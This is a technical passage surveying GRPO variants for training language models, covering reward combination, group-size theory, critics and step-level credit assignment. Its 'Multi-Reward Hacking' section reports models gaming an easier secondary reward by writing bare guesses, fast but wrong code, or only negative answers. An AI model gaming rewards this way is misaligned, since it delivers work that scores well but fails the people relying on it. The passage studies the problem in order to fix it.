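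Making several updates on each batch also helped. Once the early updates have pushed the probable successes up to the clipping limit, later updates mostly affect the improbable ones. But each extra pass over a batch added about 70 seconds to a training step that otherwise took just over three minutes.

The table shows how many of 9,600 training theorems each version proved at least once in 32 attempts during a single pass through the data.

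| Training | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| Standard GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two passes per batch | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward and two passes | 8,065 |

The last three versions also used a stronger KL penalty. On its own, this penalty stopped the decline at large numbers of attempts but did not substantially improve results. The unlikeliness reward slightly lowered the success rate for one or two attempts, so it suits tasks where a verifier can pick out the one good answer among many.

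Deng and colleagues later found a similar tradeoff for individual tokens. They estimated how much reinforcing or penalizing each token changes the probability of the correct answers in its group. Giving more weight to tokens that raise this probability improved the accuracy of the model's most likely answer. Giving more weight to tokens that lower it left more probability for alternatives and improved success over many attempts on competition mathematics.

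### When the most variable reward dominates

Designers often add several rewards together before GRPO normalizes the total. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reward with the largest spread then dominates the advantage. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is σ_i/σ, where σ_i is the standard deviation of that reward and σ is that of the total. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98.

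MO-GRPO normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results:

$$A^{\mathrm{MO}}=\sum_i\frac{R_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

In the same example, both correlations become 0.71. The next table shows the results of the two methods for four invented translations into Japanese, each rewarded separately for accuracy and readability.

| Translation | Accuracy | Readability | GRPO advantage | MO-GRPO advantage |
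|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | −1.09 | −0.14 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.70 | +0.22 | +0.56 |
| C | 0.66 | 0.60 | −0.65 | −0.35 |
| D | 0.56 | 1.00 | +1.53 | −0.07 |

Readability varies more than accuracy, so GRPO reinforces D, the least accurate translation. MO-GRPO favors B, which does fairly well on both.

The real experiment had a similar result. Training Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60, and the model sometimes answered in simple English instead of Japanese. With MO-GRPO, readability ended at 0.69 and accuracy at 0.66. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, rated MO-GRPO's translations above the untrained model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GRPO's.

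Before training, 14.7% of the same model's outputs were not in Chinese when it was asked to translate into Chinese. The share rose to 68.7% with GRPO and 70.7% with GRPO without the division by σ, but fell to 5.6% with MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for the wrong language to the reward also reduced the share, to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO, and the judge then rated the two methods almost equally.

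Ichihara and colleagues also tested a slot-machine problem with 50 actions and three rewards, whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. MO-GRPO improved all three rewards, while GRPO improved the less noisy ones slowly or not at all. Fifty actions is still a small set, and the translation models chose from an ordinary vocabulary of tokens.

### When the easier reward takes over

Putting rewards on the same scale doesn't help if one is much easier to earn. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer under 200 tokens. Short correct solutions existed, but the models learned to write only a guess, about nine tokens long.

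Suppose a group of eight contains one long correct answer, three short wrong ones and four long wrong ones. The table gives the advantages under four ways of combining the rewards. The last column covers a group of three short and five long answers, all wrong.

| Rule | Long, correct | Short, wrong | Long, wrong | Short, wrong, when none is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.29 |
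| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | +2.61 | −0.17 | −0.52 | +1.29 |
| MO-GRPO | +1.87 | +0.91 | −1.15 | +1.29 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | 0 |

Adding the rewards with equal weights reinforces each short wrong answer as strongly as the correct one. MO-GRPO reinforces each short wrong answer less, but the three together still receive more advantage than the correct answer. Giving brevity a small weight works in this group but fails in the group with no correct answer. The answers there differ only in brevity, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight, and even a weight of 0.1% would give each short answer an advantage of +1.29.

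Li and colleagues prove that this can determine the outcome of training. In a model with three actions, GRPO converges to the action that favors the easier reward under any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for earning either one. This happens even if the policy initially prefers the action that favors correctness. The proof uses average updates and also covers GRPO without the division by σ, so removing the division alone does not prevent this when the rewards have equal weight.

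Their fix, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), pays the secondary reward only when the attempt earns the primary one:

$$R=R_P\cdot\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}$$

Here R_P is the reward for correctness, R_A is the secondary reward and λ is its weight. With λ = 1, a wrong answer gets 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a short correct answer 1. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. In the third column, any negative final answer received the secondary reward, although only about 5% of the problems had one.

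| Training reward | Correct within four attempts, with brevity reward | Average length, with brevity reward | Correct within four attempts, with negative-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 tokens | 63.4% |
| Equal sum | 22.0% | 9 tokens | 4.1% |
| 90% correctness, 10% secondary | 21.3% | 9 tokens | 61.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 21.7% | 9 tokens | 2.1% |
| TAG | 58.1% | 175 tokens | 63.2% |

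TAG made answers 44% shorter than training on correctness alone, but scored about 5 points lower. The 90/10 weighting limited the effect of the negative-answer reward on this model. With the same weighting, however, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B gave negative answers almost every time and had a success rate of only 4.0%.

The method also worked on programming problems with a secondary reward for fast code. Adding the two rewards with equal weight reduced Qwen3-4B's success rate within four attempts from 59.3% to 35.0%, because the model wrote fast programs that gave wrong answers. TAG kept the success rate at 59.5% and reduced the average running time from 486 to 434 milliseconds.

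TAG can also choose the primary reward automatically. It trains a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and picks the reward that changes the model least, on the theory that a shortcut usually requires unusual behavior. This method picked correctness in every test, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee a good reward. A reward the model can hardly earn might also change it very little. A designer who already knows which reward matters most can skip these trial runs and apply the formula directly.

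## Choosing the group size and whether to keep a critic

GRPO has no critic to train, but the designer has to choose how many attempts to make at each task. Larger groups give a more accurate baseline, but they use up attempts that could have gone to other tasks or further updates.

### How close a group average comes to a perfect critic

Zhou and colleagues study a simple version of GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Let s_i be the gradient of the log-probability of attempt i, and R_i its reward. Subtracting the others' average amounts to comparing attempt i with every other attempt j and averaging the results. Each pair then appears twice, once as s_i(R_i − R_j) and once as s_j(R_j − R_i), and these add up to (s_i − s_j)(R_i − R_j). The estimated gradient is therefore an average over all pairs of attempts:

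$$\hat g=\frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac12\,(s_i-s_j)(R_i-R_j)$$

Statisticians call this kind of average over pairs a U-statistic and have studied its errors since the 1940s. If one of eight attempts succeeds, 7 of the 28 pairs contain the success. Each of those 7 pairs makes the success more likely and the failure in that pair less likely, while the other 21 have no effect.

Suppose the rewards on a task have variance σ². A perfect critic subtracts the true average reward, so the advantages also have variance σ². The average of the other G − 1 attempts is itself a noisy estimate, with variance σ²/(G − 1), which raises the variance of the advantages to

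$$\sigma^2\Big(1+\frac{1}{G-1}\Big)$$

The increase is 33% for groups of 4, 14% for groups of 8 and 1.6% for groups of 64. If the size of an attempt's gradient is unrelated to its reward, the squared error of the estimated gradient grows by roughly the same percentage. Zhou and colleagues prove more generally that the squared error with a perfect critic shrinks in proportion to 1/G, and that the extra error from using a group average shrinks in proportion to 1/G².

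In a test on 500 arithmetic questions with a half-billion-parameter language model, GRPO's error with groups of 8 was already close to that of a perfect critic. With groups of 32 or 64, the two errors were almost the same.

However, this perfect critic predicts only once per task, before the attempt begins. PPO's critic makes a new prediction at every step, so its prediction can drop when an attempt starts to go wrong. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a group average can replace that kind of critic in long tasks.

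### What the convergence proofs assume

Zhou and colleagues also prove, under nine assumptions, that training converges. If the learning rate at update i is proportional to 1/i, the gap between the trained policy and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/n after n updates. With a constant learning rate, the gap may stop shrinking at a level that depends on the noise in the updates.

| Assumption | Needed for | Large networks |
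|---|---|---|
| Rewards stay within fixed limits | All the results | Usually true |
| On a given task, an attempt's reward is unrelated to the size of its gradient | Proving that no other baseline per task does better | Doubtful |
| The gradient changes smoothly with the weights | Convergence | Plausible for moderate weights |
| The gradient is large whenever the policy is far from the best | Convergence, group-size formula | Doubtful |
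| The learning rate is constant and small, or proportional to 1/i | Convergence, group-size formula | Possible, but the safe size is unknown |
| The weights stay within a bounded region | Distribution of the final gap | Reasonable |
| The best weight settings form a convex set with the same curvature | Distribution of the final gap | Doubtful |
| The noise in the updates settles into a stable pattern | Distribution of the final gap | Hard to check |
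| The gradient always leads toward the nearest best setting | Distribution of the final gap | Doubtful |

The assumption that the gradient is large far from the best policy rules out plateaus, which are common when success is rare. The convexity assumption is doubtful because neural networks have symmetries. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections leaves a network's outputs unchanged, but averaging the weights of the two versions usually gives a worse network.

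The size of the gradient can be related to the reward. Suppose one weight controls the log-odds of success and the success rate is 10%. With the true average of 0.1 as the baseline, a success gives an update of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and a failure gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With a baseline of 0.9, both give 0.09, so there is no noise. A perfect critic is therefore not always the best baseline. A real network has far too many weights for one baseline to cancel all the noise, but the claim that a perfect critic is optimal still depends on assuming that the size of the gradient is unrelated to the reward.

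GRPO may still converge when the assumptions fail, but the proofs can't then predict how fast.

### The group-size formula

Suppose each update uses B tasks with G attempts at each. In the bound that Zhou and colleagues prove, noise in the updates enters through

$$\frac{c_1}{B}+\frac{c_2}{BG}+\frac{c_3}{BG^2}$$

The constant c₁ measures how much the gradients of different tasks differ, c₂ the noise that would remain with a perfect critic, and c₃ the extra noise from using a group average. If the number of attempts per update is fixed at N, then B = N/G, and the expression becomes

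$$\frac1N\Big(c_1G+c_2+\frac{c_3}{G}\Big)$$

The first term rises with G because larger groups leave room for fewer tasks. The last term falls because the baseline improves. Setting the derivative to zero gives c₁ = c₃/G², so the best group size is

$$G^*=\sqrt{c_3/c_1}$$

The budget N multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't affect the best G. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a designer can tune the group size once for a given model and dataset and keep it for longer or larger runs. They acknowledge that the formula minimizes an upper bound on the gap and may not minimize the gap itself.

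The next table uses invented constants, with c₁ = 1 and c₂ = c₃ = 1,024. The earlier calculation of baseline noise implies that c₂ and c₃ are roughly equal.

| Attempts per update | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 32 | G = 128 | G = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.50 |
| 4,096 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Groups of 32 are best at both budgets, but groups of 8 and 128 are only about 7% worse because most of the noise comes from c₂, which doesn't depend on G. A designer can therefore miss the best size by a factor of four with little loss, and would need many runs to find the best size by experiment.

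The paper's own experiments have this difficulty. One trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on grade-school mathematics, with 1,024 attempts per update and five runs per group size. Groups of 32 did best at every checkpoint from 300 updates onward, as the formula predicts, but most of the differences were not statistically significant.

The other experiment varied the budget. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model once for each combination on the harder MATH set and measured these test accuracies:

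| Attempts per update | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 | G = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 76.8% | 74.9% | 77.5% | 76.3% | 78.2% | 77.4% |
| 2,048 | 77.0% | 76.8% | 77.0% | 77.9% | 78.2% | 76.7% |
| 4,096 | 76.9% | 77.1% | 77.0% | 76.7% | 77.0% | 77.6% |

The best group size was 64 at the two smaller budgets and 128 at the largest. Zhou and colleagues suspect the cause is the limited number of training problems, which their theory doesn't account for. The shift could also be noise. In the first row, accuracy falls by about 2 points between groups of 4 and 8, then rises by more than 2 points at 16. The formula predicts a single peak, so random variation between runs is probably at least as large as the accuracy differences used to pick the best size.

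### Experiments with much larger groups

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, reached a different conclusion after about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three language models. They tested group sizes from 8 to 2,048 on two sets of mathematics problems, one easy and one hard. Before training, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters solved the easy problems 30% to 60% of the time and the hard ones at most 6% of the time.

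The best group size rose with the total number of attempts and then leveled off. On easy problems it reached 512, and larger groups didn't improve results further. On hard problems it leveled off earlier, and groups of 512 gave worse final results than smaller ones. Cheng and colleagues explain that large groups use many attempts on problems the model still can't solve, while small groups allow more updates on problems where it already has some success.

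Part of the disagreement comes from what each experiment held fixed. The formula lets the designer trade tasks for attempts within each update, but the main experiment in *IsoCompute Playbook* always used 32 problems per update, so larger groups meant fewer updates within the same budget. With a small budget, the policy needs those updates to move away from its starting point. A large budget allows enough updates even with larger groups, which reduce noise. The convergence bound of Zhou and colleagues also implies that the best group size grows with the budget when the number of tasks per update is fixed.

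But this doesn't explain everything, because the best group size on easy problems still rose with the number of updates when Cheng and colleagues fixed the number of attempts per update at 8,192, which is the situation the formula describes. Repetition may be one reason, since small groups repeat the same problems far more often in a long run, which encourages overfitting. With groups of 8, each update uses 1,024 problems, so the model goes through all 6,000 easy problems in about six updates, compared with about 190 for groups of 256. When the researchers used only 500 problems, groups of 512 overfitted as well, and the best size fell to 256.

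Their other explanation is interference, in which learning one problem makes the policy worse at another. Their theory for a simple bandit, where separate parameters prevent interference, favors more updates rather than larger groups. In real training, some easy problems ended with a success rate near zero, and this happened less with groups of 128 than with groups of 8 at the same total budget. Zhou's formula seems to imply the opposite remedy, and neither paper resolves the conflict. In that formula, c₁ is large if tasks pull the weights in different directions, so the best groups are smaller and each update covers more tasks.

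Other results suggest that the best size depends on the budget. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tried groups of 4 to 32 on 7-billion-parameter models. Small groups did better with little compute and large ones with more, so the paper advises against a universal setting. *BroRL* (2025) continued training a model with groups of 512 after 3,000 steps with groups of 16. The average score on one set of tests rose from 52.0 to 54.2 in 191 further steps. Each of those steps used eight times as many attempts as before, so counting steps makes the method look more efficient than it is.

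Larger groups don't always help, even when the total number of attempts grows with them. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the score on one task rose from 0.17 with groups of 8 to 0.65 with groups of 64, then fell to 0.55 with groups of 128. On another task, the score barely changed beyond groups of 32.

*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) found that small groups did better in the video game Snake, where a language model chooses from a short list of named moves. Each update used one group, so a budget of 6,144 attempts allowed 192 updates with groups of 32 but only 12 with groups of 512. At a low learning rate, the group sizes gave similar results. Raising the rate fivefold increased the return on the easiest level from 0.587 to 0.900 for groups of 32, which then did better than larger groups. Doubling that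 higher rate made training collapse. Comparing group sizes at only one learning rate can therefore lead to choosing the wrong size.

Cheng and colleagues increased the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the number of attempts per update, which worked better than keeping it constant or increasing it in direct proportion to the number of attempts. For example, going from 1,024 to 4,096 attempts would double the learning rate.

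### When a critic helps

*Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with PPO outside language models, on five simulated control tasks with ten runs each. CartPole has two actions, pushing a cart left or right to balance a pole, and Acrobot has three. The other three tasks use continuous motor commands, up to 17 numbers per step for a humanoid.

PPO with its critic did better than GRPO on every task except CartPole. On CartPole, PPO often reached the maximum score and then got worse, so better settings might have closed the gap. When PPO used a simpler baseline instead of the critic, such as a running average of past returns, it did about as well as GRPO.

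This doesn't contradict the theorem about perfect critics, because GRPO here gives every step in an episode the same advantage. If an episode has 1,000 steps whose rewards vary independently and equally, each step's reward accounts for only 0.1% of the variation in the total. A critic that makes a prediction at each step can remove much of the noise from the other steps' rewards. The problem was worst for HalfCheetah, a running robot whose episodes never end early. None of the critic-free methods learned to run without discounting, and GRPO worked best with a discount factor of 0.9. In the other tasks, an early fall or success made good and bad episodes easier to tell apart.

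Groups of 8 generally did better than groups of 16 to 128. Small groups allow more frequent updates, but most of the advantage remained when the researchers compared policies after the same number of updates. They suspect a flaw in the grouping. In language model training, all the attempts in a group start from the same prompt, but these groups combined episodes from simulators that had started in different random states, so an episode could beat its group average because it had an easier start.

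This flaw can explain why larger groups brought little benefit, but not why they did worse. A random group of 8 episodes is on average as mixed as a random group of 64. Another possible cause is that the learning rate, which was the same for all group sizes, was too low for large groups.

*GR2PO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each step its own advantage without training a critic. The method simulates many robots in parallel, calculates each robot's discounted future return at every step, and compares these returns across robots at the same step. Future returns matter because an action can earn a high immediate reward and then cause a fall. For example, a lunge might earn 3 points before the robot falls, while a careful step earns 2 points and lets the robot earn 2 more on each of the next 99 steps. The lunge has the higher immediate reward, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the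 careful step has a return of about 127, compared with 3 for the lunge.

The table gives average returns over five runs. Like PPO, SAC is a standard algorithm with a critic.

| Robot | GR2PO | GRPO with immediate rewards | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 6,335 | 1,013 | 6,610 | 6,847 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 5,024 | 130 | 5,965 | 5,294 |
| Humanoid | 8,331 | 87 | 9,484 | 7,279 |

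GR2PO reached 84% to 96% of PPO's return and beat SAC on the humanoid. The GRPO column is a weak comparison because that version ignored everything after the current step, while de Oliveira and colleagues used the return of the whole episode. GR2PO also trained for 80 to 400 million steps, compared with 1 million in the experiments by de Oliveira and colleagues, so it may have succeeded partly because it used far more data.

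The robots in a group still don't share the same state, so one that has just fallen and restarted may be compared with one at full speed. Medium-sized groups did best. With small groups, performance rose quickly but leveled off lower, and large groups needed more steps than the budget allowed.

The warehouse scheduler makes 10,000 assignments per shift and can earn reward after each one, so it resembles these robots more than a language model that gets one score per answer. A critic is probably worth keeping for the scheduler. For short answers with a single final score, a group average gives most of a critic's benefit without a second large network.

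### Step-level groups for long tasks

Some language-model agents also take many steps per task. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced GiGPO, which finds states that several attempts reached. For each of these states, it compares the discounted returns that followed each action, then adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

Suppose an agent makes two attempts at an online shopping task. In the first, it opens the wrong item from the results page, goes back, opens the right item and buys it for a reward of 1. In the second, it clicks "next page" and never finds the item. The agent made all three choices from the same results page. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 for opening the wrong item, 0.9 for opening the right one, and 0 for clicking "next page". The GiGPO column below shows how these returns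 compare after dividing by their standard deviation.

| Choice on the results page | GRPO advantage | Added by GiGPO | Added by GraphGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the wrong item | +1 | +0.48 | −0.32 |
| Open the right item | +1 | +0.91 | +1.35 |
| Next page | −1 | −1.39 | −1.03 |

GiGPO ranks the three choices correctly, but still rewards opening the wrong item because that attempt eventually succeeded. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces GraphGPO, which instead measures how far each choice leaves the agent from success. Like RewardFlow, it merges all attempts into one graph of states. Success is one step from the right item's page and three steps from the wrong item's page, where the agent has to go back first. A page with no known route to success is treated as one step farther away than the farthest page that has a route, so its distance here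 is four. A choice that leaves the agent *d* steps from success earns 0.9^(*d* + 1), which gives 0.81, 0.66 and 0.59, and comparing these values gives the last column. Adding the GRPO advantage still leaves the wrong item with a total of +0.68.

This kind of misplaced credit is common. In early training on ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks, 22% of the steps in failed attempts brought the agent closer to its goal, while 65% of the steps in successful attempts did not. The table shows success rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.1 million products. All methods without a critic used groups of 8.

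| Source | Test | PPO with critic | GRPO | GiGPO | GraphGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO paper | ALFWorld | 54.4% | 72.8% | 86.7% | – |
| GiGPO paper | WebShop | 51.5% | 56.8% | 65.0% | – |
| GraphGPO paper | ALFWorld | – | 77.9% | 90.9% | 92.7% |
| GraphGPO paper | WebShop | – | 71.4% | 73.8% | 78.7% |

GRPO scored nearly 15 points higher on WebShop in the later paper than in the earlier one, and GiGPO's lead over it shrank from 8 points to about 2. A critic also looked better with a larger model. In the GiGPO paper, PPO, which uses a critic, beat GRPO by about 3 points on both tests at 7 billion parameters, although GiGPO scored higher than either.

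*ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retested GiGPO on a 4-billion-parameter model that had first learned from successful examples. GiGPO raised success on ALFWorld from 62.4% to 81.1%, but lowered it slightly on WebShop (57.7% to 56.6%) and in the box-pushing game Sokoban (83.9% to 82.7%). Replacing groups in which every attempt had the same outcome improved GiGPO's results on WebShop and Sokoban, but lowered its ALFWorld result to 60.6%. Step-level groups can clearly help, but how much depends on the task and the rest of the training setup.

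GiGPO's extra calculations, including the search for shared states, took about half a second in a training step of about six minutes. More than 65% of the states in ALFWorld appeared more than once, so GiGPO had many to compare. If no state repeats, GiGPO, like RewardFlow, uses only the ordinary GRPO advantage.

### How the number of actions matters

A larger action set can affect the best group size by making good actions rarer in the samples, although the number of actions doesn't appear in the formula. The table shows the expected number of useful groups (those with at least one success and one failure) in an update of 1,024 attempts, assuming all tasks have the same success rate.

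| Success rate | 128 groups of 8 | 16 groups of 64 | 2 groups of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73 | 16 | 2 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At a success rate of 10%, small groups cover many more tasks than large ones. At 0.01%, the rate for an untrained scheduler with 100 good assignments in a million, only about one update in ten contains a success, whatever the group size. Larger groups make a success on any given task more likely, but they don't increase the expected number of successes from a fixed number of attempts.

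*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reduces the waste by varying how it uses attempts from group to group. Its method used the same total number of attempts as GRPO but cut training compute by about 48% and matched or improved accuracy. The models had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and could already solve some of the problems, so the result is weak evidence about a policy that almost never succeeds.

The number of actions also affects the convergence guarantee. The proof requires a constant μ such that the squared length of the gradient is always at least 2μ times the remaining gap to the best policy. For the untrained scheduler with a separate parameter for each assignment, the squared length is about 10⁻¹⁰ and the gap is almost 1, so μ can be at most 5 × 10⁻¹¹. At the step size of 0.4 used earlier, the proof would then guarantee halving the initial gap only after at least 17 billion updates. With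 exact gradients, the scheduler would need about 2.5 million updates, which is far fewer but still impractical.

A critic can apply what it learns from a rare success to similar states in later updates, whereas GRPO calculates a new baseline for every group. But neither method can learn until an attempt earns a reward.
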